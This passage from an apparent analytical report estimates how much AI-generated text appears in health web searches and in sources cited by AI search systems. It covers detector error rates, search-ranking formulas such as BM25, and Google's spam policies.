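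Companies' tests of their own detectors deserve some caution. Emi and Spero, of Pangram, reported that GPTZero missed 10% of AI text, while Adam and colleagues, most of whom work for GPTZero, reported that Pangram missed 12.8% of AI-written research abstracts. The two papers used different texts and different versions of the detectors, but in each one the company's own detector performed better.

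Graphite's false positive rate of 1.84% is higher than the zero rates reported elsewhere, probably because Graphite used ordinary web pages. Desai and colleagues removed material such as machine-translated spam and old web text with an AI summary added later. Graphite labeled articles as human-written based on their publication dates, so a few may contain AI text that publishers added later. A survey of health pages would include similar material, so 1.84% is a more realistic figure for the web than zero.

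### Why so many articles escaped

Pangram made no errors on Allaham and Diakopoulos's curated texts but missed nearly a third of the 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported on. GPTZero did almost the same, missing about 30%. Part of the gap between the curated texts and the articles may come from the labels, because nobody had confirmed who wrote each article.

The researchers' figures imply that both detectors called the same 23 articles human. If AI had written all 105 articles and the detectors erred independently, one would expect both to call only about 10 of them human. Some of the 23 may therefore be human-written articles on sites that mostly publish AI text, or both detectors may tend to miss the same kinds of AI writing.

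Editing probably also causes detectors to miss AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written versions that software had reworded. On their own set of reworded AI texts, Adam and colleagues reported much higher detection rates of 93.5% for GPTZero, 57.3% for Originality.ai and 49.7% for Pangram. These results differ too much for any single miss rate to apply to edited pages in general.

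Mixed authorship creates a different problem, because people disagree about how much AI editing makes a text AI-written. When AI made only light edits to human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the definition. Some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used label a text AI-written after any AI edit, even one that changes about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram applies the label only when AI editing exceeds a certain amount.

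Desai and colleagues also separate the prose from the ideas. If a pharmacist writes notes on the magnesium trials and a model turns them into an article, the ideas are human and the prose is AI. The distinction matters for health pages because the article's accuracy may come from the pharmacist's knowledge.

Error rates also depend on how researchers count "mixed" verdicts. If Allaham and Diakopoulos had accepted only Pangram's clear AI verdicts, it would have detected 55% of the 105 articles rather than 69%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting mixed verdicts as AI sharply raised Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human writing it labels as AI. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its lower-confidence verdicts.

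None of these tests measured error rates on health pages written for the public. Scientific writing is probably the closest match, and it was the hardest category in Epoch AI's imitation test. Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages, GPTZero 24% and Originality.ai 29%, compared with 1% to 5% of the fiction. Most content farms presumably don't imitate a particular scientist, so these figures may be too high for them. But the figures suggest that results from blogs and fiction may not carry over to medical text.

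Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero on texts in 24 languages, and it detected 97.6% of the AI-generated ones. Machine translation is harder to classify, because a person may have written the original while software chose every word of the translation. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false positive figures because they suspected that machine translation had played a part in some. This uncertainty is a serious problem for assessing the French content farms that Manach found, because many of their articles were translations of real journalism.

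### Correcting an estimate

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. It includes some human pages and leaves out some AI pages:

flagged share = (true share × sensitivity) + (human share × false positive rate)

Since the human share is 1 minus the true share, the formula can be rearranged:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

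Allaham and Diakopoulos found that Pangram flagged about 16% of the sources that AI search answers cited. Graphite's error rates (98.6% sensitivity and a 1.84% false positive rate) give a corrected share of (16 − 1.84) / (98.6 − 1.84), or about 15%. With the 31.4% miss rate from the reported sites, sensitivity drops to 68.6% and the corrected share rises to about 21%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos call their 16% a lower bound because Pangram misses some AI text. This holds only if the AI pages it misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags. With Graphite's error rates, the wrongly flagged pages outnumber the missed ones, so the true share is slightly below 16%.

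The corrected share of 21% is also uncertain because the miss rate was estimated from only 105 articles. That rate could reasonably be from about 23% to 40%, which would put the corrected share between 19% and 24%. The articles came from seven news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites, and may not resemble the sources that AI search answers cite.

### When one flag in four is wrong

The formula corrects a total but cannot show which flagged pages are really AI-generated. The chance that a flagged page is AI-generated depends on how common AI text is among the pages checked. The table applies Graphite's error rates for Pangram to 10,000 pages.

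| | AI wrote 5% of pages | AI wrote 50% of pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages | 500 | 5,000 |
| AI pages flagged | 493 | 4,930 |
| Human pages | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Human pages flagged | 175 | 92 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 26% | 2% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. Where AI wrote 5% of the pages, about one in four flagged pages was written by a human, because there are many more human pages to misclassify. If the detector also missed 31.4% of the AI pages, it would catch only 343 of the 500, and about one flag in three would be wrong.

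A detector's flag is more likely to be correct on an anonymous supplement site, where AI text is more common, than on a site where it is rare. Allaham and Diakopoulos found flagged pages on PubMed Central, a US government archive of research papers. Some of those flags may be false, and even the correct ones would not show that the government used AI, because outside researchers write the papers.

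Wrong flags are less of a problem when whole sites are judged. If 500 of 10,000 sites were AI-generated, the method would correctly flag about 493 of them and wrongly flag about 11 others, at the rates He and Govindan measured. About 2% of the flags would then be wrong, provided the method works as well on real sites as on the test sites.

### Authorship is not accuracy

Better detectors could bring all these error rates close to zero, but they would still show only whether a person or a model wrote a page. A perfect detector would flag the model-written article that describes the magnesium trials correctly as well as the one that recommends a dangerous dose. It would pass the wellness blogger's promise to cure insomnia within a week, because a person wrote it. Emi and Spero themselves warn that AI detection does not reliably show whether a text is true, and they advise readers to check its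 sources.

Using a detector to screen pages for accuracy can make a collection less accurate. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, articles that a small model compiled from search results were correct more often than the original pages, but a perfect detector would have removed the model's articles.

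## How much AI-generated text appears in health searches

The only direct figure for health comes from one audit, which found that about one in six of the sources AI search systems cited on health questions were AI-generated. The true share may be nearer one in five. No known study has counted AI-generated pages in the organic results for symptoms, medicines or supplements. In general searches, AI wrote roughly 10% to 20% of the results, compared with about half of all new articles.

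### AI text on the web as a whole

Estimates of pool contamination range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers count different pages.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency with a commercial interest in search traffic. It sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and averaged the results of three AI detectors. It estimated that AI had mainly written 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The share reached about 50% in early 2025 and stayed level for five quarters. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* cautions that many articles now mix human and AI writing, so the division between human and AI articles is less clear than the figures suggest.

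Academic estimates are lower. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. They ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the longest paragraph of each page and estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025.

In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages archived between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran a free version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the English ones, then corrected for both detectors' errors. They estimated false positives from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, and false negatives from texts of known authorship.

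The lowest estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which used the same free version of Pangram but did not correct for its errors.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles in English | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites in English | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
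| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, old and new, in any language | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in English | July 2026 | 10% |

Estimates vary partly because some pages were written before ChatGPT existed. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages published since ChatGPT's launch, the AI share was over a third, compared with 10% overall. But according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the higher figure covers only dated pages, which may not be typical.

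Two studies of the same archive, a month apart, put the AI share of English pages at 10% and 32.8%. Age does not explain the gap, but differing definitions may account for some of it. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that AI had probably written or substantially edited. Visokay and colleagues defined AI text more broadly, as any text that a language model generated or revised. They also adjusted for AI text that the detectors missed, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, the share could reasonably be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

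The studies' findings on growth also differ, but could both be right. Graphite found a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before that. If AI writes half of new articles, its share of all articles will keep rising because older articles are mostly human-written. That would not make the rise speed up, though, so the acceleration probably comes from other kinds of pages. About four-fifths of the increase since 2021 was on sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, that get few links from important sites.

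For health searches, the type of site matters more than the overall average. In August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages, and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages, which belong mainly to US government bodies and universities. Bestvater and colleagues found a similar pattern at lower levels, about 9% for .com and 1% for .gov and .edu. A reader who looks up magnesium on the NCCIH site is therefore much less likely to be reading AI text than one who uses a typical commercial site.

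Less is known about languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 17.0% of pages with no English contained AI text, about half the share for English-only pages. The estimate combines all other languages, so it could hide large differences between them. It also relies on a single detector, because Binoculars, another detector, caught only about 15% of AI text in a test on other languages. No figure was found for health pages in any language other than English.

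### AI text in search results

AI-generated text appears to make up a smaller share of search results (exposure contamination) than of new articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases in June 2025 and kept the English-language articles. Surfer's AI detector classified 14% of all these articles, and 7% of those ranked first, as AI-generated.

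In Graphite's own tests, this detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for those error rates lowers the overall share to about 10% and the share in first place to about 3%.

The contrast with AI's 50% share of new articles exaggerates the effect of ranking. Google's results include many articles from before ChatGPT, which would lower the AI share even if Google ignored quality. A fair test would compare AI and human articles of the same age.

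Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, reported a higher figure in *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results* (2025). It tracked the top 20 Google results for 500 popular informational searches, such as "what are carbohydrates", and classified 19.1% of the articles as AI-generated in January 2025. The same method flagged 2.3% of pages from before the release of GPT-2 in 2019, and most of those flags were presumably false. The reported share rose from 11.5% to 18.0% between September and October 2024. Google's results may have changed, but a change in the detector or the sample could also explain the increase.

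The closest academic count comes from He and Govindan, who searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025, using the titles of wikiHow articles. The top 20 results led to 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable text to classify. AI had written most of the text on 13.6% of these. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

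He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds because their detector misses text from newer models. In September 2026, it missed all 67 sites that they had made with the latest AI tool from Wix, a website-building company. Their Bing results included HackySackGame.com, an address that was unused in 2013 but later hosted advice about injuries.

None of these studies reports a separate figure for health. Graphite's text gives results for seven of its ten subject categories, and health is not among them. The only evidence about symptom searches is anecdotal, such as Android Authority's report that AI-generated medical answers from Quora ranked well on Google.

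AI-generated text probably makes up a larger share of search results for data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online, than for questions that government agencies and hospitals have covered well. Shops and affiliate sites may fill the results for data voids. An average for all health searches would hide this difference, so a useful survey would report the two separately.

### AI text in the sources that AI answers cite

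Graphite also measured the share of AI-generated articles among those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. It turned about 1,000 of its search phrases into questions and put them to both systems. For each system, the detector classified 18% of the cited articles as AI-generated, or about 14.5% after the same correction. These questions also covered general subjects.

Allaham and Diakopoulos provide the only figure for health searches. They selected 257 health queries and 175 political ones from a public collection of questions people asked AI search systems between March and May 2025. They added 280 environmental questions from users of a climate chatbot, for a total of 712. All the queries were in English, and the researchers removed those specific to countries other than the United States. The health queries covered supplements, vaccines, medicines, and physical and mental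 health problems. One person asked whether it was safe to combine Zofran, a nausea medicine, with the laxative bisacodyl.

The audit worked as follows:

1. A program typed each query into the public websites of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, to see what an ordinary user would see.
2. It collected the sources that each answer cited. The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different sources. About 12% of the answers to health queries cited none, a higher share than for the other two topics.
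3. Another program extracted the text of 19,154 sources, or 73%. The rest included PDFs, videos and pages that had disappeared.
4. Pangram classified each text. The researchers counted 3,056 as AI-generated, or 16%, leaving out another 283 that Pangram labelled only as "possibly AI".

As the previous section showed, correcting this 16% for detector errors gives about 15% to 21%, depending on how much AI text Pangram misses.

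Across all topics, the AI-generated share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Only ChatGPT's percentage matches the totals published elsewhere in the paper, but recalculating the others changes them by about one point at most and does not change the ranking.

The paper's appendix also gives the counts for health. Dividing each system's AI-generated health sources by all the health sources it cited produces the following shares:

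| System | Health sources cited | AI-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,072 | 655 | 31.6% |
| Gemini | 1,744 | 316 | 18.1% |
| Perplexity | 1,972 | 237 | 12.0% |
| ChatGPT | 3,121 | 200 | 6.4% |
| All four | 8,909 | 1,408 | 15.8% |

In an audit of four companies' AI systems, Copilot cited an average of about 2.5 AI-generated sources per health query, while ChatGPT cited fewer than one despite citing more sources overall. The audit does not explain this difference, and the companies may have changed their systems since.

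### Problems with the health figure

Allaham and Diakopoulos report a slightly different overall share for health, 16.3%, which is 1,408 divided by 8,640. The calculation has two problems.

The first is double counting. The 1,408 includes a page once for each system that cited it, but the 8,640 counts each page only once. The other topics are counted the same way, so the AI-generated sources for all three add up to 3,633, although the paper reports only 3,056 different ones. Counting pages once per system in both numbers, as in the table above, gives 15.8%, so the double counting makes little difference to the health figure.

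Double counting may not explain the whole discrepancy. The numbers of sources cited by each system add up to 27,264, only 998 more than the number of different sources. If repeats accounted for all 577 extra AI-generated sources, 58% of the repeats would have to be AI-generated. That is possible but seems high, since 16% of the sources that the researchers could read were AI-generated.

The second problem, which matters more, is that the 8,640 includes pages whose text the program could not extract, so Pangram could not flag them. If the program could read 73% of the health sources, as it could of the whole sample, the flagged share of readable sources rises from 15.8% to about 22%. Counting each page only once gives about 19%, assuming repeats were as common in health as elsewhere. The published 16.3% is therefore probably too low for readable pages, before any correction for detector errors.

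The paper is also inconsistent about which topic had the highest proportion of AI-generated sources. In the introduction it is environmental queries, but in the results it is health, at 16.3% against 13.3% for the environment. Environmental answers did cite more AI-generated sources than health answers, 1,633 against 1,408, because they cited more sources altogether. One passage also swaps the numbers of health and political queries. The figure of 257 health queries fits the paper's other calculations.

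Despite these errors, the list of sites shows where much of the AI text came from. Pangram flagged all 41 pages cited from biologyinsights.com and all 13 from medshun.com. Copilot cited biologyinsights.com more than any other source of AI-generated health pages. Gemini and ChatGPT cited more AI-generated health pages from PubMed Central, the archive of research papers, than from any other source, although Pangram flagged only 4% of the pages cited from it across all topics. AI-generated sources can therefore range from anonymous websites to scientific papers that researchers wrote with AI.

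Blocking a few sites would remove only a small part of the AI-generated pages. Of the 6,258 sites whose text the program could read, 1,754 had at least one AI-generated page among the sources, and two-thirds of those had only one. The 35 sites with the most AI-generated pages accounted for about a quarter of all such pages.

### Herbal books and science videos

People also search for health information in shops and on video platforms. *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* (Fraiman, 2025), a study for Originality.ai, covered 558 English-language paperbacks that appeared in Amazon's herbal remedies category between January and September 2025 and had an average rating of at least four stars. The company's detector classified 455 of them as likely AI-written.

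The detector checked free sample pages, descriptions and author biographies, not whole books. Samples often contain introductions and tables of contents, and an author might use AI for those but not for the rest. The rating threshold also excluded most of the category, which had at least four times as many new books as were checked. Originality.ai sells AI detection and uses the article to urge Amazon to check every book with an AI detector, so it has an interest in a high figure.

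The article also claims that 77% of the titles used AI for the sample, the description and the biography. This cannot be right as stated, because the detector flagged only 38% of the biographies. The 77% may refer only to books with enough text in all three.

Even with a large margin of error, AI text appears to be far more common in this category than on the web as a whole. For most of the summer of 2025, the category's bestseller was *The Natural Healing Handbook*, whose supposed author, Luna Filby, has no other online presence. By October it had 518 reviews and an average rating of 4.7 stars, though one buyer who wanted help with blood sugar complained that a recipe's instructions used different ingredients from the ones it listed.

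The available figure for video is much lower. For *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) searched YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 for ten topics that medical students find difficult, such as the urea cycle. They judged 57 of the 1,082 relevant videos (5.3%) to be AI-generated and carelessly made. These videos attracted views, likes and comments at about the same rate as the others, though 57 is a small sample for this comparison.

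The researchers checked the videos for signs of AI themselves because they considered detection software unreliable. One person watched at least 30 seconds of each longer video and passed suspicious ones to three reviewers, so convincing AI videos could have gone unnoticed. Free tools for making video were also limited at the time. Patients are more likely to search for supplements or symptoms than for the urea cycle, but no count of AI-made videos about supplements or symptoms was found.

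### How many of the pages are wrong

None of these counts of AI text measured how often health pages give wrong advice. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the claims in the sources that Pangram flagged. Jones and colleagues defined slop by lack of care, so a video could qualify even if everything in it was correct.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy rises with AI text on the web in general by comparing the AI share of each monthly sample with its rate of false statements. They found no significant relationship (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27), although most of the US adults they surveyed expected errors to become more frequent as AI text spread.

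This is weak evidence that AI text is harmless. With 33 monthly samples, only a correlation of about 0.34 or stronger would be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. Monthly averages could also hide a problem in one subject. For example, AI-generated pages about supplements might contain more errors than human-written ones, while AI-generated pages about car repair contained fewer, leaving the average unchanged.

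To find out whether AI-generated health pages are wrong more often than human-written ones, people with medical training would have to check both kinds on the same questions, without knowing which were which.

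## How search ranking treats AI-generated pages

In laboratory tests, ranking software often places AI-generated pages above human-written ones, but on Google, human-written pages tend to rank higher. The laboratory rankers compare only text, whereas Google also uses links and a site's record, and demotes or removes some mass-produced pages as spam. These measures probably work least well on obscure queries, which include many searches about supplements.

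### Scoring by matching words

A keyword ranker scores a page by how often it contains the words in the query. The best-known formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, give it in this form:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × (k₁ + 1) × tf(w, d) / [k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl) + tf(w, d)]

The sum runs over every word w in the query q, and d is the page.

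- tf(w, d) is the number of times the word appears on the page.
- IDF(w) is a weight for rarity, equal to log[(N − df(w) + 0.5) / (df(w) + 0.5)]. N is the number of pages in the collection, and df(w) is the number that contain the word.
- |d| is the length of the page and avgdl is the average length. Long pages contain more of every word, so the formula makes an allowance for length. The setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how large the allowance is.
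- k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops helping. However often a word appears, it cannot add more than k₁ + 1 times its IDF.

Someone who wants to know whether shilajit, a tar-like supplement, is safe with the common antidepressant sertraline might search for "shilajit sertraline". If an index holds a million pages, of which 200 mention shilajit and 2,000 mention sertraline, the IDF weights are about 8.5 and 6.2. With k₁ at 1.2, a common setting, three pages of average length would score as follows.

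| Page | "Shilajit" | "Sertraline" | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital page on sertraline | 0 times | 10 times | 12.2 |
| Pharmacist's guide with one sentence on the pair | Once | Once | 14.7 |
| AI article written for the query | 5 times | 5 times | 26.1 |

The AI article scores more than twice as high as the hospital page, and it would get the same score whether it called the combination safe or dangerous.

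### Scoring by matching meaning

Keyword scoring misses a page that calls sertraline "an antidepressant" and never uses its name. Dense retrievers, the other basic type of ranker, get around this by comparing meanings:

1. A neural network converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents what the text is about.
2. It converts the query into a list of the same length.
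3. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The total, called the dot product, is the page's score.

A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, one for supplements and one for antidepressants. (The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) The query might be (0.7, 0.7), the hospital page (0.1, 1.0) and the AI article (0.7, 0.7). The hospital page scores 0.07 + 0.70 = 0.77 and the AI article 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. An article written for one query can therefore score well under this method too, even without repeating the exact words. Accuracy again has little effect on the score, because "safe to combine" and "unsafe to combine" concern the same subject and can have similar embeddings.

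A search system can also have a language model rank a set of pages for a query. This takes far more computing power than BM25, so it is hard to do for every query on a large search engine.

### Why supplement queries are more exposed

Unlike the shilajit query, "type 2 diabetes symptoms" matches pages from hundreds of hospitals, charities and government agencies that use all of those words several times. Because BM25 caps the benefit of repetition, many of these pages score close to the maximum, and a new AI article can score only slightly higher. The search engine therefore has plenty of sound pages and can use other signals to pick the best.

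There may be only two sound pages about taking shilajit with sertraline. If a search engine shows ten results, weaker matches fill the other eight places. An operator could produce ten AI articles on this for $5 at the price in the break-even example. The engine also gives rarer words more weight, so "shilajit" counts for more than "sertraline", and even an authoritative page on sertraline starts well behind if it doesn't mention shilajit.

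Such gaps keep appearing because new products, brand names and combinations with medicines come out faster than researchers can study them, while the symptoms of common diseases change little from year to year.

### The NAVER experiment

Yu and colleagues, who work for the South Korean search company NAVER, measured what happens to search results as AI-generated pages accumulate.

1. They took 1,000 queries with known answers from MS MARCO, a public collection for training and testing search systems. They used Google to find ten web pages for each.
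2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 more pages per query. Each combined a random selection of the original ten. The instructions told the model to act as a search marketing specialist and to include the originals' rare keywords.
3. The researchers added these pages one at a time, which raised the AI share of the pool from zero to two-thirds.
4. BM25 and GPT-5-nano each ranked the pages. GPT-5-nano then answered the query from the results, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared its answer with the known one.

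| AI share of the pool | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When AI pages made up 33% of the pool, each query had ten original pages and five AI ones, so AI pages could fill at most half of the top ten. Their share of 43% to 45% means that, on average, more than four of the five reached the top ten. When AI pages made up 67% of the pool, they took about eight of the ten places, leaving about two for the ten pages that Google had originally returned.

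The share of correct answers hardly changed, even though the sources became less varied. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice that most of the sources had changed. The steady accuracy is unsurprising, since the judge model had marked 67% of the AI pages as correct and only 52% of the originals. A page compiled from several others is more likely to contain the expected answer.

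In a second version, the researchers added deliberately false pages. They used one prompt to write a clickbait draft and another to replace its facts with plausible errors. With BM25, these pages took up 14% of the top ten results when they made up a third of the pool, 24% when they made up half, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. With GPT-5-nano, they never took up more than 0.1%. The share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 at the highest level of contamination, and from 68.4% to 67.9% with GPT-5-nano.

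The false pages differed from the others in more than accuracy, so the results do not show that a language model can recognise false pages and BM25 cannot. The false pages were written without using the original pages, so they probably matched the queries less closely, and their clickbait style may have counted against them. The judge also marked 38% of these supposedly false pages as correct, yet GPT-5-nano ranked nearly all of them outside the top ten, so it was probably reacting to something other than truth. The experiment did not include false pages that reused the originals' keywords and sober tone, though a supplement seller would have good reason to publish such pages.

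The first version has its own weakness, because GPT-5-nano wrote the pages, ranked them and answered from them. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) cites several studies in which language models used as judges overrated AI text. That could explain some of GPT-5-nano's rankings but not BM25's, because BM25 only counts words. BM25's results more likely came from the instruction to include rare keywords. The queries covered general subjects and weren't specific to medicine.

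### Whether rankers favour AI text as such

BM25 does not favour AI text that wasn't written to match the query. Huang and colleagues (2025) had the model Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections without changing their meaning, then ranked both versions together. With queries written by people, BM25 ranked the human versions higher in all eight collections. It also favoured human answers over ChatGPT's in a separate collection of questions on medicine, finance and other subjects.

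When GPT-4 reworded the queries, the advantage of human text shrank in all eight collections and slightly reversed in three, although one of the reversals was too small to be statistically significant. For one simple keyword ranker, the researchers proved a limit that explains the pattern:

average score ≤ C − KL(Q‖D)

KL(Q‖D) measures how far the word frequencies in the documents (D) differ from those in the queries (Q), and is zero when they match. Since C depends only on the queries, documents that use words in the same proportions as the queries can score highest on average. The researchers extended the argument to BM25, where the gap in word frequencies had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking advantage.

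People's search queries tend to share words with human-written pages, which gives those pages a small advantage under BM25. Content farms can cancel this advantage by writing for known search phrases, as the NAVER pages did. AI search systems may also weaken it, because a model writes the queries in query fan-out.

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers ranked AI text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency they named "source bias". Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the test in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and got the same result. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE put the AI version of a correct passage first for 24.7% of queries and the human version first for 15.3%.

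They then noticed that every retriever in the original test had been trained on MS MARCO, the collection that Yu and colleagues later used for their queries. One retriever, Contriever, is available both with and without this training. Before training on MS MARCO, it ranked the human version first for 27.7% of the scientific claims and the AI version first for 22.7%. After training, it ranked the human version first for 24.0% and the AI version first for 31.0%. Other retrievers not trained on MS MARCO favoured AI text on one collection and human text on another. The preference therefore comes largely from the training and is not built into neural rankers.

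Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Five of the retrievers had been trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a query. All five favoured AI text on every collection, though not every difference was statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results.

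Two of the collections are medical. With higher places counting for more, the five trained retrievers gave AI versions 53% to 54% of the top five places on NFCorpus, which covers nutrition and medicine, and 57% to 67% on a collection of COVID-19 research. Neutral retrievers would have given them 50%. This is the closest available evidence on health, and it suggests a slight to substantial preference for AI versions.

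Researchers disagree about why retrievers prefer AI text. *Perplexity Trap* argues that they overrate predictable text, which AI text usually is. Xion and Nejdl tested this with the retrievers' own measure of predictability and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that more predictable passages scored only very slightly higher (a correlation of about 0.02 to 0.03) across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. They propose more broadly that passages people label as relevant tend to be more fluent and specific, as does AI text, so a retriever learns to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. Correcting for this in the training examples, or removing the corresponding part of the embeddings, reduced the preference. A search company could do either, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google has the problem.

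### Google's rules on mass-produced and health pages

Google allows AI-generated pages. It tells site owners that generative AI is useful for researching a topic and organising original work, but warns that using it to produce many pages "without adding value for users" may count as spam. Google introduced its policy against this practice, which it calls scaled content abuse, in March 2024. The policy extended an earlier ban on automatically generated content to cover mass-produced content of little value "no matter how it's created", according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024).

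Google's current spam policies prohibit, for example, rewording scraped articles, combining content from other pages without adding anything, and spreading pages across several sites to hide their number. Google uses software and human reviewers to find violations, and it may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. The NAVER pages were made in much the way the second example describes, though they were correct more often than their sources. The rule concerns the publisher's purpose and the page's value to readers, so it could apply to an accurate compilation but not to a single original article that recommends a dangerous dose.

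Another rule covers expired domains, web addresses that someone buys for their old reputation. One of Google's examples is selling medical products at an address that once belonged to a medical charity. A separate policy covers outside material that a site hosts mainly to exploit its own ranking. Forums don't count as violations, so the policy would not normally apply to the AI-generated answers that affiliates posted on Quora, although other spam rules might.

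Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the handbook for people who rate its search results, sets a higher standard for health. It groups subjects that could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety as "Your Money or Your Life". The symptoms of a heart attack clearly belong in this group. How often to replace a toothbrush is a borderline case, since slightly wrong advice would do little harm. By the same reasoning, a question about mixing a supplement with an antidepressant should qualify, while "does magnesium help sleep?" might fall in between. The handbook requires very high quality for clear cases and lists scaled content abuse among the reasons for the lowest rating.

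Google uses these ratings to measure how well its systems work and to supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results. The ratings do not move individual pages up or down. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that John Mueller of Google repeated in May 2026 that the handbook is "not a guide for search ranking". The high standard therefore shows what Google wants for health searches, but judging how far it succeeds requires other evidence.

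### What the updates have achieved

Google enforces its rules partly through spam updates, which are changes to its detection systems. It released them in March, June, August and September 2026. The March update took less than a day to finish, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google also makes broader "core updates" to its ranking.

The most detailed account of the August update comes from a search consultant. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four sites that lost much of their visibility. One, in a field the consultant calls "ultra-YMYL" (after "Your Money or Your Life"), combined template pages with AI text and stopped ranking for more than 200,000 queries. Another, which consisted of automatically generated lists of Amazon products with affiliate links and AI text underneath, stopped ranking for more than 14,000 queries.

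These cases show that Google can act forcefully against such sites, but not how many it misses, because the consultant looked for sites that had fallen. The account does not name the sites, and "ultra-YMYL" could mean finance as easily as health. It also describes spam updates as patches against sites that already rank well, which implies that some spam attracts readers for months before an update removes it.

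Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) tracked a much larger set of results in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, running 1.4 million queries on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during that period, but the average quality score of the sites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of the links for a typical query changed between rounds, so Google replaced many pages with others of similar quality.

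The study also tracked a warning that Google placed above results when it had little confidence in their overall quality. The warning appeared for 301 queries in the first round and none in the last, although many of the same queries still returned poor sites. The researchers suspect that Google dropped it in August 2024. Their software classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids, at least 29 times as many pages as had carried the warning.

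The queries came from social media posts that told people to search for something, so they included more conspiracy theories than ordinary searches do. A site-wide score also does not reflect one bad article on a good site. The study ended well before the 2026 updates, which may have worked better.

*Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US* (Solis, 2026) found that visibility in the March 2026 core update tended to move from directories and aggregators to institutions and specialist sites. That shift would help a source like NCCIH, but the analysis covered all subjects and did not separate AI text from human text. Core updates can also hurt established health publishers, several of which lost visibility in December 2025.

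Outside measurements of Google's rankings have recently become less reliable. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. Estimates of the affected share range from 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking company. No known study has counted AI-generated health pages in Google's results before and after a spam update.

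### Why live results differ from the laboratory

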